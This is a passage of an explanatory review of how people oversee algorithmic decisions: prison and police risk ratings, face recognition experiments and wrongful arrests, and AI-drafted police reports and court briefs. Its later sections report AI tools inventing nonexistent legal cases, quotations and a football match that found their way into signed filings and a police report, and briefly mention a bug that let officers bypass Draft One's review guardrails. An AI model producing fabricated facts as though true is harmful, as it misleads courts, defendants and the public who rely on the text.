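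Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that the Catalan government would update the algorithm that year. It also reported that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not done one or it had expired. An agreement rate leaves these prisoners out because staff had no rating to accept or reject.

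*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) still lists the high rate of missed reoffenders among RisCanvi's problems. Singh and Castillo built more accurate models from about 17,500 releases, 17 times as much data as the current tool was trained on, and designed them so that progress in rehabilitation lowers a prisoner's score. One of the validators said she usually lowered a rating because facts the prisoner could no longer change had too much weight. Singh and Castillo also point out that equally accurate models can rate the same person differently, and they suggest using the lowest of those ratings. An official who departs from one model's rating may therefore be giving the same rating as another, equally accurate model.

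### Professionals and laypeople with the same task

In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024), Portela, Castillo and colleagues asked 609 people to assess recidivism risk, as RisCanvi does. Most were residents of Catalonia recruited online. Another 25 were data science students or practitioners, and 43 were "domain experts", nearly all professionals recruited through the Catalan justice department.

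Each participant read 11 cases based on prisoners' records and estimated the risk of violent reoffending from the 23 factors RisCanvi uses to assess that risk. Participants outside the control groups then saw an algorithm's prediction next to their own and could revise their answer. The algorithm was a machine learning version of RisCanvi, somewhat more accurate than the original.

| Group | Share of predictions revised after seeing the algorithm's |
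|---|---|
| Domain experts | 37% |
| Online participants | 26% |
| Data scientists | 13% |

Revising generally helped, raising the average AUC of the domain experts and data scientists together from 0.64 to 0.71. The algorithm alone scored about 0.75 on these cases. With only 11 cases, this comparison is rough.

The professionals were therefore quite willing to change their minds, but the 37 per cent is not comparable with the 3.2 per cent from the prisons. The 37 per cent is how often people changed their own answer, generally towards the algorithm's. The other 63 per cent includes cases where they already agreed with the algorithm and cases where they disagreed but kept their answer.

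The two settings also have opposite defaults. In the experiment, participants who did nothing on the second screen kept their own prediction, while prison validators who do nothing keep the algorithm's. A reluctance to change an existing answer would therefore look like independence in the experiment and deference in the prisons. If validators had to record their own forecast before seeing the algorithm's, they might agree with it considerably less often, even if their opinion of the tool didn't change.

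Participants' first predictions also moved closer to the algorithm's as they worked through the cases. Like the commissioner in Dane County, they seem to have learned to anticipate its predictions. Prison staff who have used RisCanvi for years may agree with it partly because they have learned to rate people the way it does.

### Does 97 per cent agreement show deference?

Much of the agreement between staff and RisCanvi would occur even if staff did not defer to the tool. Most ratings are low and the behaviour they predict is usually rare, so a psychologist who had never seen the tool would also rate most prisoners as low risk. In Dribia's records, fewer than 2 per cent of evaluations were followed by self-harm within six months. Staff also answer the tool's questions, so the rating already contains some of their own judgement.

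But this probably doesn't explain all of it. Castillo Ocaranza, a co-author of the user study, writes that RisCanvi tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If so, officials who recorded their own view would regularly rate prisoners as higher risk than the tool does, and the override rate should be well above 3 per cent. In the interviews, staff also described deferring to the tool. One educator said that a high rating made him hesitate to propose leave, because if it went badly people would call the team stupid for ignoring the warning. A psychologist said that she could not challenge a result because she did not know how the algorithm weighted the answers.

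These are different problems, and none of them is automation bias in the strict sense. The educator's reason resembles the fear of blame that may influence elected judges in Kentucky, and it would apply even if he thought the tool was poor. The psychologist lacked the information she needed to judge the result. Others were too busy to correct a number they did not care about. Most of the mock jurors, whose screen imitated RisCanvi's, did change a wrong rating, but they had plain evidence against it and nobody would blame them for changing it.

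Staff override so few ratings that they can correct only a few errors. By a rough calculation from Dribia's figures for the full version, about 14 in every 100 ratings for violent reoffending were wrong, if only "high" counts as a prediction of violence. Nine were high ratings for people who did not reoffend violently, and five were lower ratings for people who did. If staff change about three ratings in 100, they can correct at most three of those 14 errors. Nobody could have foreseen many of the 14, but an agency that presents human review as its safeguard should not expect it to correct many errors at this rate.

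### VioGén and the women it rated as low risk

Spanish police have used VioGén, an interior ministry system, since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the resulting risk level guides the protection each woman receives. Telos reports that a 2024 New York Times investigation found that 247 women had been killed after an assessment. Fifty-five of them had a "low" rating and received no protection.

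Telos attributes all 247 deaths to an error in the system's calculations, but these figures cannot establish that. A woman with a high rating may be killed because the protection failed, and a killing after a low rating does not prove that the calculation was wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80,000 women have a low rating and one in 2,000 of them is killed, while 20,000 have a higher rating and one in 400 of them is killed. Forty of the 90 deaths then follow a low rating, even though the system has correctly identified a group at five times the risk.

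An investigator would have to check the file for what the woman had told the police to find out whether an officer should have noticed that a rating was too low. An audit by Eticas, quoted in Telos, criticised VioGén for leaving out the full history of violence, fear that the woman does not express, and economic or emotional dependence on the man. An officer who has spoken to her may notice some of this, which makes him better able to correct a rating than a prison validator who has never met the prisoner.

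Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals who use VioGén and RisCanvi to disregard their own judgement. The interviews in Catalonia partly support this for prison staff, but they point more to workload and fear of blame than to trust in the algorithm. The 3.2 per cent figure does not cover the police. The killings are also weak evidence of how officers behave, because they exclude cases in which an officer raised the rating and the woman survived. A fair test would have to include those cases and compare the officers' changes with the information in the files at the time.

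After the New York Times investigation, the ministry presented a revised system, VioGén 2, which it said would estimate the risk of another attack more accurately. Better estimates should reduce wrong ratings, but officers will still have to recognise those that remain. Telos asks why the police and judges do not tell women that they use the system to decide on protection. A woman who knew this and could see the officer's answers might spot a mistake the officer had missed.

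## Face recognition: matching experiments and wrongful arrests

Police can check a face match against existing evidence such as phone records, which they cannot do with a forecast of violence. But they may have no such evidence when a search first returns a name, so often the first check is whether someone comparing two pictures thinks they show the same person. Psychologists have tested how well people make this judgement, and two arrests in Detroit show what can happen when it is wrong.

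### Ten innocent matches

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) describes two uses of the software. At a passport gate, it compares a traveller's face with one photo and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. In a criminal investigation, it compares an image of an unknown person with every face in a database.

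Suppose a database holds photos of 10 million people, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If the police search for a man who is not in the database, they should expect about ten matches, all of them innocent people. The chance of getting no matches is about 1 in 22,000. If he is in the database and the software finds him, he will be one of about 11 matches. A match can therefore be more likely wrong than right even when the error rate is one in a million.

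Many systems return the most similar faces in ranked order. A system that always returns eight faces will do so even when the culprit is not in the database. The innocent people on the list will tend to resemble him, since software more easily confuses people of the same sex, age and race. The reviewer then has to tell the culprit from people the software chose because they look like him.

### Passport staff and the list of eight

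In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this task with real Australian passport photos. The software searched more than a million photos for the eight faces most similar to an applicant's. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photo of the applicant. They then shuffled the faces, and participants had 18 seconds to pick the applicant or say the applicant was missing.

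| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who used the software at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff scored slightly below the 50 per cent that someone would have got by answering "not there" every time. That strategy would never catch a fraudster, but the comparison shows how often the staff picked a wrong face. Years in the job made no difference, and individual passport officers and examiners ranged from 20 to 85 per cent correct.

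The examiners did better mainly because they chose fewer wrong faces. They correctly rejected lists without the applicant about 25 percentage points more often than the others. When the applicant was on the list, they wrongly said "not there" about as often as everyone else. This pattern is encouraging for police work, where a wrong choice can put an innocent person under suspicion. But the study included only seven examiners, and White and colleagues could not tell whether the examiners' advantage came from training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability.

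In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 36 students had unlimited time but still got only 45 per cent of the lists for adult applicants right. Carragher and Hancock summarise White and colleagues' results as 45 per cent correct both when the applicant was on the list and when he was not. At those rates, if the applicant were on half of 100 lists, people would pick the right face about 22 times and an innocent person at least 27 times. Innocent picks would outnumber correct ones by more if the applicant were on fewer than half of the lists.

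The researchers had to include the applicant unusually often to get enough data in a short session. At a real passport office, perhaps one application in 400 is fraudulent. Staff there could not flag half of all honest applicants, so they presumably choose much more cautiously, but this may also make them miss more fraudsters.

People did better in an older study, making errors on about 30 per cent of ten-face line-ups. The photos in that study were taken minutes apart, while White and colleagues' photos of adult applicants were taken nearly ten years apart on average. The longer gap cannot explain why people also did badly on lists that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues suggest that software searching millions of photos finds closer look-alikes than a researcher with a small collection can. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also makes the reviewer's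 job harder.

### Labels that change the standard of proof

Reviewers usually know that the software has rated two faces as similar. In three experiments reported in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) labelled pairs of faces with words such as "same" or "different". People judged the pairs less accurately when the labels were wrong. Fysh and Bindemann suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces.

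Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this explanation in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, half of which showed the same person, and excluded 33 who failed a check with celebrity photos. One group saw no labels. The others saw every pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or by another person. Half of these volunteers saw one label on a given pair and half saw the other, so the labels were right only half the time.

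| Label | Said "same" when it was the same person | Said "same" when they were different people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

A "same person" label produced eight more false matches per 100 pairs of different people than a "different people" label did. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the labels were as likely to help as to harm.

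To find out what had changed, Howard and colleagues used signal detection theory, which measures how well people distinguish matching faces from non-matching ones and, separately, how much evidence they need before they say "same". Suppose a volunteer rates the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10 and says "same" at 6 or above. A distracting label would make her ratings less accurate, while a persuasive label would leave them as accurate as before but lead her to say "same" at 5. The results fitted the effect of a persuasive label, so telling people to look harder at the faces may not remove it.

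However, the label was not the main cause of false matches. Many strangers look alike in photographs, and volunteers wrongly matched 17 per cent of the pairs that showed different people even when the pairs were labelled "different people".

Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than distrusted a computer's. A second person who checks a match knowing what the first one decided is in much the same position as these volunteers. Checks by a second person are a common safeguard, and the EU AI Act will require them for some biometric matches.

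### People who did worse than their software

Howard and colleagues' labels were no better than chance, whereas good modern software is right far more often than most people. Carragher and Hancock therefore tested people with much more accurate help. In five experiments, British adults recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84 with a system's answers. The researchers asked them to correct the system's mistakes and, in all but one experiment, told them how accurate it was.

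| Accuracy of the system alone | People alone | People with its answers |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 90.5%, with errors on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5%, with errors on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |

Every accurate system helped people, but on average they still did worse than the system alone. With the best system, the average participant got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong. The system made only two mistakes, so at least 12 of the 14 came from rejecting a correct answer. People also accepted some of the system's errors, so over-reliance and under-reliance occurred in the same experiment.

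In one experiment, Carragher and Hancock chose easy pairs of faces, which at least 89 per cent of earlier participants had judged correctly without help, and had the system give wrong answers for eight of them. They expected people to notice these errors, accept the system's other answers and outperform it. But participants did no better than those whose system made its errors on hard pairs, and a wrong label still reduced accuracy on the easy pairs, though by less than on the hard ones.

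The nearly useless system did no detectable harm, even in the experiment where people were told only that it was right on "most" trials. They apparently noticed that its answers were poor. A reviewer may therefore learn to ignore bad software but still miss a rare mistake by good software, because she has fewer chances to notice one and more reason to trust the answer.

The errors were partly artificial, because the researchers made them by reversing some answers from real software that had judged every pair correctly. In most of the experiments, they reversed the software's least confident answers. The easy errors were less realistic because the researchers chose them by how well people had done on those pairs.

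### Judging the faces before seeing the answer

In the mock verdicts, many people who had judged a case correctly changed their answer after seeing a wrong AI rating. Face matching gives a similar result. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher showed 129 Americans pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants judged whether each pair showed the same person, saw an automated system's answer, and then answered again without another look at the faces.

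Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, again below the system's own 92.3 per cent. On the pairs where the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31 to 45 per cent of its initial level, depending on the time allowed. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that, when the system contradicted them, participants abandoned about half of their wrong answers and about four in ten of their right ones.

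Participants did have some sense of when they might be mistaken. When the system was wrong, they changed their answer in its favour on 33 per cent of the pairs where they had been guessing, but on only 7 per cent of those where they had been "definitely" sure. Having less time also made them change their answers more often. The experiment found no clear evidence that time pressure made them accept more of the system's errors, but with only two errors at each speed, it could easily have missed such an effect.

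### When the software was never wrong

Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used the real answers of a system that made no mistakes on the study's 160 pairs of faces. They told participants, all Londoners, that the system had been over 99.9 per cent accurate on similar tests. Only 16 pairs showed different people, to reflect how rare impostors are at a border. No participant scored 100 per cent, although copying every answer from the system would have achieved that.

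One group saw only the words "match" or "mismatch", while another saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. The system improved both groups' ability to tell matches from mismatches by about the same amount. But the group that saw only words became more inclined to say "match", and therefore more likely to miss an impostor. People who saw scores could tell when an answer was near the threshold, and they relied on the system less in those cases.

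Mismatches may be harder to spot when they are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite a study in which people missed nearly half of the mismatches when these made up 10 per cent of pairs, but a quarter when they made up half. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* describes the evidence as mixed because two other studies found no significant difference. Police searches have the opposite balance. Nearly everyone on a list of look-alikes is the wrong person, so an officer who treats each name as a probable match misunderstands the results.

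### Similarity scores and criminal records

A police face recognition search may show the reviewer other information besides faces. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested two kinds, a confidence score from the software and facts about the candidate's past. They showed 149 American adults a real security image of a suspect and three similar-looking people, whom the researchers had found online and presumed innocent. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the suspect, then chose one of them or "none of them".

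In the first task, the researchers randomly assigned the three faces scores of 98, 90 and 84, which were presented as the software's. Participants rated the face with the top score as the most similar, giving it an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But the scores did not affect whom they chose. Of the 110 people who picked someone, about a third picked each candidate.

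In the second task, each candidate came with a randomly assigned fact about his life. One had convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison when this crime took place, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 43 chose the man with the convictions, 22 the man who had been in prison and 19 the Coast Guard veteran. A criminal record may be a reason to investigate someone, but it does not make his face look more like the one in the picture. If a detective counts the record when he compares the faces and again when he weighs the other evidence, he will overestimate the strength of the case against the man.

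The 22 people who chose the prisoner picked someone who could not have committed the crime. Stewart and Kukucka think some of them noticed that he had been in prison but not when he was there. Participants were inattentive, as 128 of the 149 made at least two mistakes in a six-item check of what they had read. The researchers had planned to exclude people who did badly on the check, but kept them all.

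This was one of the objections in the journal's published reviews of *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. Reviewers also noted that participants had no training and did each task only once, whereas a professional can learn how far to trust the software. The culprit was never among the candidates, so the experiment could not show whether the extra information also helps people find the right man. The first task used only white faces and the second only Black faces. Most participants were white, and people find it harder to compare faces of another race, which may be why only the biographical facts changed their choices.

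The objection that the participants were untrained carries less weight because many investigators who use face recognition are untrained too. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found that only 5 per cent of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained users across seven federal agencies had made nearly 60,000 searches. A more serious limitation is that the lists did not include the culprit. The study is therefore good evidence that people often choose someone from a list of innocent people, but it cannot show how much accuracy a police force would gain or lose by hiding the extra facts.

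Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the scores, at least until the reviewer has recorded a decision, whereas Mueller and colleagues recommend showing scores instead of a bare "match". The two proposals suit different purposes. If the reviewer has to give the best single answer from everything available, she can use a real score to see when the software's result is uncertain. If the police want her opinion as a separate check on the software, she should form it before she sees the score. Earlier research has found that combining independent judgements by people and software can be more accurate than using either alone, which favours hiding the score until she has decided, when there is time for that.

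### Two arrests in Detroit

In October 2018, a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched a photo database with a still from the shop's security video, and an examiner reported an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams as a possible match. The report said the match was an investigative lead, not grounds for an arrest.

A Detroit detective put the licence photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. The contractor picked Williams, though she had seen the thief only in the video.

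The police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, about ten months after the search, and held him for some 30 hours. When detectives showed him a picture of the thief, he held it next to his face and told them that it was not him. The examiner and the contractor had already made the same comparison and got it wrong. Williams had posted a video of himself driving home from work at around the time of the theft, but before the arrest nobody had asked him for an alibi. Prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks later.

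In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking committed less than three weeks earlier. A face recognition search had returned an old police photo of her, and the victim had picked her from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when she was arrested, but according to her lawsuit, there was no sign in the victim's account or the security video that the woman involved was pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the case the following month.

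In both cases police leadership blamed poor detective work rather than the software. That is partly fair, since the detectives could have looked for an alibi or asked whether the carjacker was pregnant. But the experiments suggest that attentive people will accept some wrong matches too. A police force that uses these searches should expect its reviewers to approve some wrong matches, and should not treat each such approval as an individual lapse.

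Detectives in both cases had evidence available that contradicted the match, such as Woodruff's visible pregnancy, so these cases are closer to automation bias in the strict sense than anything in the Dutch or Catalan risk ratings. It is less clear that trust in the software explains what the police did, because by then a witness had also picked the suspect from a line-up.

### Why the line-up added so little

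A line-up normally tests a suspicion that the police formed for reasons other than the suspect's appearance. If detectives suspect a man because his fingerprints were at the scene, and he is innocent, he should be no more likely to resemble the culprit than the other people in the line-up are, so a witness who picks him provides new evidence. But if the police suspect him only because software found his face similar to the culprit's, a witness may pick him because of the same resemblance, even if he is innocent.

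Suppose, with invented numbers, that a witness picks a guilty suspect from a line-up 60 per cent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10 per cent of the time. A guilty suspect is then six times as likely to be picked. If the police thought there was a 25 per cent chance that the suspect was guilty, a pick should raise their estimate to 67 per cent. But if the suspect closely resembles the culprit, the witness might pick him 40 per cent of the time even if he is innocent. A guilty suspect is then only one and a half times as likely to be picked, and a pick should raise the estimated chance of guilt from 25 to just 33 per cent.

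The line-up in Williams's case was even weaker. The contractor had seen the thief only on video, so the police had three opinions, from the software, the examiner and the contractor, all based on the same footage. The carjacking victim had at least seen the culprit in person, but she could still mistake a look-alike for the woman she remembered.

The other faces in the line-up matter too, because the suspect will stand out if they resemble the culprit less than he does. Software could search for more suitable faces, but Mueller and colleagues warn that this may produce unfair line-ups. In their study, the software's similarity scores agreed only moderately with people's ratings (a correlation of about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Faces that the software rates as similar may therefore look quite different to a witness.

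The software's list is an even poorer test than a line-up. A proper line-up contains one suspect and several people the police know to be innocent, so a witness who picks one of them has clearly made a mistake. On a list of search results, everyone is a potential suspect, and any choice gives the police a name. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as similar-looking people who died before it happened. A reviewer who picked one of them would reveal that she was choosing by resemblance alone.

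### Detroit's new rules

Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or solely because a witness picked the person from a line-up that followed directly from such a search. They need other reliable evidence that connects the person to the crime. The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks and an audit of cases since 2017 in which the police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

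The rule about line-ups matters because a department that required only "additional evidence" could have counted the contractor's choice as that evidence and arrested Williams anyway. The new rule also does not depend on finding reviewers who are unusually good at comparing faces, because it assumes that some wrong matches will get past them. It will help only if detectives look for evidence that could clear the suspect as well as evidence against him. A detective who found that Williams lived near Detroit, for example, would have learned almost nothing, since millions of other people live there too.

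### Why known arrests cannot give an error rate

Wrongful arrests show that both the software and the people who check its results can fail, but not how often they do. Suppose two police departments each run 1,000 searches and each make one wrongful arrest. In the first, the software gives 400 wrong leads and officers reject 399. In the second, it gives two and officers reject one. The first department has much worse software and much better reviewers, even though both departments have the same number of wrongful arrests.

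Measuring how well officers catch errors requires records of the wrong matches they rejected, which police forces rarely publish. In 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said the software would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time if the police used it alone. If he was roughly right, officers must have been discarding most of the matches it returned. But he said this at a public meeting and gave no records to support it. His figure also doesn't show whether officers discarded matches because the faces looked different or because other evidence ruled the person out.

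The number of wrongful arrests is uncertain too. Journalists and lawyers learn of a case mainly when the accused can show their innocence and finds out that the police used face recognition. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence, or never learns of the face recognition search, will not appear in any count. People with good alibis are therefore probably overrepresented in publicised cases, which would make evidence against a match seem easier to find than it usually is.

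White and colleagues suggest measuring reviewers' errors directly by inserting known matches into the lists that staff check at work. A police force could also add lists that contain only innocent people and count how often an examiner picks someone. Like the experimenters, the force would know the right answers, but it would be testing its own staff on the kind of images they normally see.

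## AI-written text in police reports and court filings

Readers can check an AI-written police report or legal brief right away, which they can't do with a risk score. An officer can replay the recording, and a lawyer can look up the cited cases. But a brief may contain dozens of claims, whereas a face match is only one. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) describes a language model as a generator of plausible text with no internal concept of legal truth. It writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, so the reader can't tell from the prose which ones to check.

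### From body camera to signed report

The best-known product for drafting police reports is Draft One, made by the body camera company Axon. According to the ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties organisation, an officer selects a video and the software transcribes the audio. OpenAI's GPT-4 then turns the transcript into a first-person account in the usual format of a police report, and the officer can edit this draft.

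The transcription software may get a word wrong, or the language model may attribute a remark to the wrong person. Checking the recording would reveal either error. An omission is harder to notice because there is no false sentence to question. The draft is based only on the audio, so if an officer silently watches a man drop a bag, she has to add that herself. Unlike the Catalan validator, who did not know the prisoners, she witnessed the events. But she reads the software's account before writing her own, and the mock verdicts suggest that this order can influence her judgement.

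Axon told Ars Technica that an officer must edit, review and approve every report and remains fully responsible for it (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*). The product also has guardrails meant to deter officers from submitting a draft unread. A bug has let officers get around them at least three times, according to a passage of the article reprinted by beSpacific.

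### The missing first draft

Axon also said that Draft One follows long-standing police practice, in which only the final report is saved. The comparison is reasonable if the officer wrote every version, but when software writes the first draft, discarding it removes the best evidence of what the officer corrected.

In July 2025 EFF, an American digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. EFF found that readers often cannot tell which parts of a report the AI wrote. The group campaigns on such issues, but Axon has confirmed that the drafts are not kept. Some departments cannot find their AI-assisted reports. A police captain in Lafayette, Indiana, told Politico in 2024 that his department had no way to search for them, and EFF got the same answer six months later. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, puts a disclosure on each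 AI-assisted report. StateScoop reported that the office produced more than 3,000 of them between December 2024 and March 2025.

An auditor who has the signed reports and the recordings, but not the AI drafts, can measure how accurate the reports are but not how well officers reviewed the drafts. Suppose the auditor finds 45 errors in 200 signed reports. Assuming the officers added no errors of their own, they corrected a quarter of the errors if the drafts contained 60, and nine in ten if the drafts contained 450.

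California's Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed in October 2025, would make this comparison possible. According to the California Legislature's analysis, reports must disclose the use of AI and name the program, the officer must sign to confirm that she reviewed the contents and that the facts are true, and the police must keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report. The police must also record who used the AI, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, presumably so that lawyers cannot treat the software's words as her own earlier account.

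Utah also requires officers to certify that they checked the report for accuracy, according to EFF (2025). A signature shows who is responsible, but it is weak evidence that the officer read the report carefully. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) notes that supporters of these tools emphasise the time they save. An officer who checks every sentence against the recording will save less time.

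### Invented cases in a Georgia murder appeal

Lawyers have long had a duty to check what they file, and Georgia's Supreme Court has a rule requiring it. But in *Payne v. State*, a murder case, a prosecutor and a trial judge missed false citations, according to the court's account (Justice Land, 2026).

Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI software to draft a proposed order for the judge and briefs opposing the request. She did not verify the citations. In September 2025, the judge denied the request in an order that Leslie had largely prepared and that cited cases that did not exist.

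The Supreme Court discovered the problem. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), the chief justice told Leslie at a hearing in March 2026 that at least five of the cited cases did not exist and at least five more citations did not support the claims made. A program that only checked whether each case existed would have missed the second group, because someone has to read the cases to find those errors.

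Leslie first said that she did not believe the citations had been in her version of the order. The justices replied that her earlier briefs had cited the same cases. She later admitted using AI and identified 12 more bad citations, in addition to nine the court had listed. The justices found at least one more bad citation she had missed, and one case she had described as merely irrelevant appeared not to exist.

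The court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and required extra training. It also cancelled the trial judge's order and told the judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had drafted. It did not decide whether Payne deserved a new trial, so the judge may refuse one again, using real citations.

Each reader may have assumed that someone earlier had checked the text. Trust in a machine cannot easily explain the judge's mistake, since the text came from a prosecutor. The justices disagreed about how far people may rely on others' work in this way. The majority admonished the district attorney's office as well as Leslie, but two justices objected that a district attorney must be able to rely on her staff.

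### Six briefs in Nevada County

Prosecutors in Nevada County, California, continued to submit false citations after a judge had warned them about the problem. In *Petitioner's Reply in Support of Motion for Sanctions and Proposed Order*, Santina, White and colleagues (2026), who represent one of the defendants, count six briefs with false citations in four criminal cases. The district attorney's office accepts that filings in four cases contained errors that showed signs of AI use. It says prosecutors filed the faulty briefs within about four weeks, while the defence lawyers say four months.

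One brief, filed on 13 August 2025, cited 12 cases and constitutional provisions. Only one of them existed and was cited accurately throughout. At a hearing in another case on 28 August, a judge told the office's second-in-command about invented quotations. She says the office immediately warned its staff and told them to check earlier filings. A week later, a prosecutor filed a brief arguing that Kyle Kjoller should stay in jail before trial, and it cited three nonexistent cases. Anyone who looked up the references would have found unrelated cases, including one about whether a butter knife is a deadly weapon.

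According to Santina and colleagues, the court and defence lawyers found all the invented authorities and the prosecutors found none. The prosecutors' office later reviewed 18 months of its briefs and reported finding only minor citation errors, which it did not attribute to AI. The defence lawyers say the office has not explained how it did the review.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026) describes a sworn declaration by Madison Maxwell, the prosecutor responsible for three of the four cases. Maxwell said she had used AI to edit documents without knowing that it could insert nonexistent cases. She said that her supervisor had encouraged staff to use AI but that the office had no policy or training on it. She could not say with certainty which errors came from the AI and which were her own. Editing tools pose a particular risk because a lawyer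 who has already checked her citations may see no reason to check them again after the AI edits the document.

If her account is right, she misunderstood the tool, as did many lawyers in early cases of this kind who thought a chatbot worked like a legal database. She also failed to look at evidence that would have exposed the errors, which is the "weak" form of automation bias. The two explanations overlap because a person who believes that software retrieves real cases has little reason to look them up.

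In August 2026 an appeals court appointed a judge to investigate and consider sanctions against the Nevada County district attorney. His office told CBS News that it had taken corrective measures and would work with the investigator (*Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI*).

### When the other side has to check

Defence lawyers in Nevada County caught several of the errors, but they argue that courts should not depend on them to do so. The Daily Journal quoted them as saying that neither the public defender, whose budget is less than half the district attorney's, nor the busy trial court could check every case cited in every prosecution brief.

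Checking a sample works well only if a brief contains many errors. Suppose it has 20 citations and a lawyer picks five at random to look up:

| Invented citations out of 20 | Chance that the lawyer finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 10 | 98% |

Only one of the 12 authorities in the Nevada County brief was reliable, so checking any two would have revealed a problem. A brief with a single invented case is much more likely to escape notice, which means the errors that become public are probably worse than the typical AI error. Government Technology's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated Errors* reported that a tracker by researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 800 US cases over three years with false citations linked to AI.

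### A football match that never took place

Police forces can pass on false information in the same way. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, advised Aston Villa not to give tickets to fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match in November. After public criticism, the group asked West Midlands Police for a written report so that it could reconsider.

The report described a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. A member of the force told inspectors that the error came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had told inspectors and members of parliament that the force had not used AI for the report. In the letter *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke, 2026) found that an operational commander had written the report, apparently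 with approval from the most senior level. The intelligence commander was not involved, and some of the material had never gone through the force's intelligence unit.

The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies Cooke listed, and the only one he traced to AI. The report also gave the number of Dutch officers deployed at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam as 5,000. The force's own records gave about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. Cooke concluded that the force had shown confirmation bias about the fans' behaviour. Its weak checks let through human exaggerations as well as the AI error, so banning Copilot would have removed only a small part of the problem.

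The invented match probably did not cause the original ban, because the written report came eight days after the group's first decision. But the group had intended to rely on the report when it reconsidered. Journalists questioned the report's accuracy in November, and in January 2026 the home secretary said she had no confidence in the chief constable (The Irish Times, *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief*, 2026).

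### Leftover chatbot phrases

Readers notice when a writer forgets to delete a chatbot's remarks. Davis Vanguard's *Yolo County Judge Flags AI-Generated Language in Court Document* (2026) reports that a California prosecutor spotted the phrase "Here's a polished professional version" in a defendant's treatment report, and that the judge asked for more careful documents. Such a phrase shows that someone used AI and probably did not proofread the text well, but not that the facts are wrong. The prosecutor would not have had this warning if the writer had deleted the phrase.

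A judge in the Argentine province of Chubut sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The written judgment contained a phrase left over from an AI tool. Three appeal judges, Estefanía, Zacchino and Dal Verme, annulled the conviction because they could not verify how the judge had produced his reasoning. The province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed them in March 2026. Its ruling, *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, held that appeal judges should review the reasons a judge gives, not the tools he used, and that breaking the rules on AI does not by itself invalidate a judgment.

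This approach works for invented citations, which a reader can check from the text alone. It works less well if a judge has let software weigh the evidence, because the written reasons may look sound even if the judge never thought them through.

### How well do legal readers catch errors?

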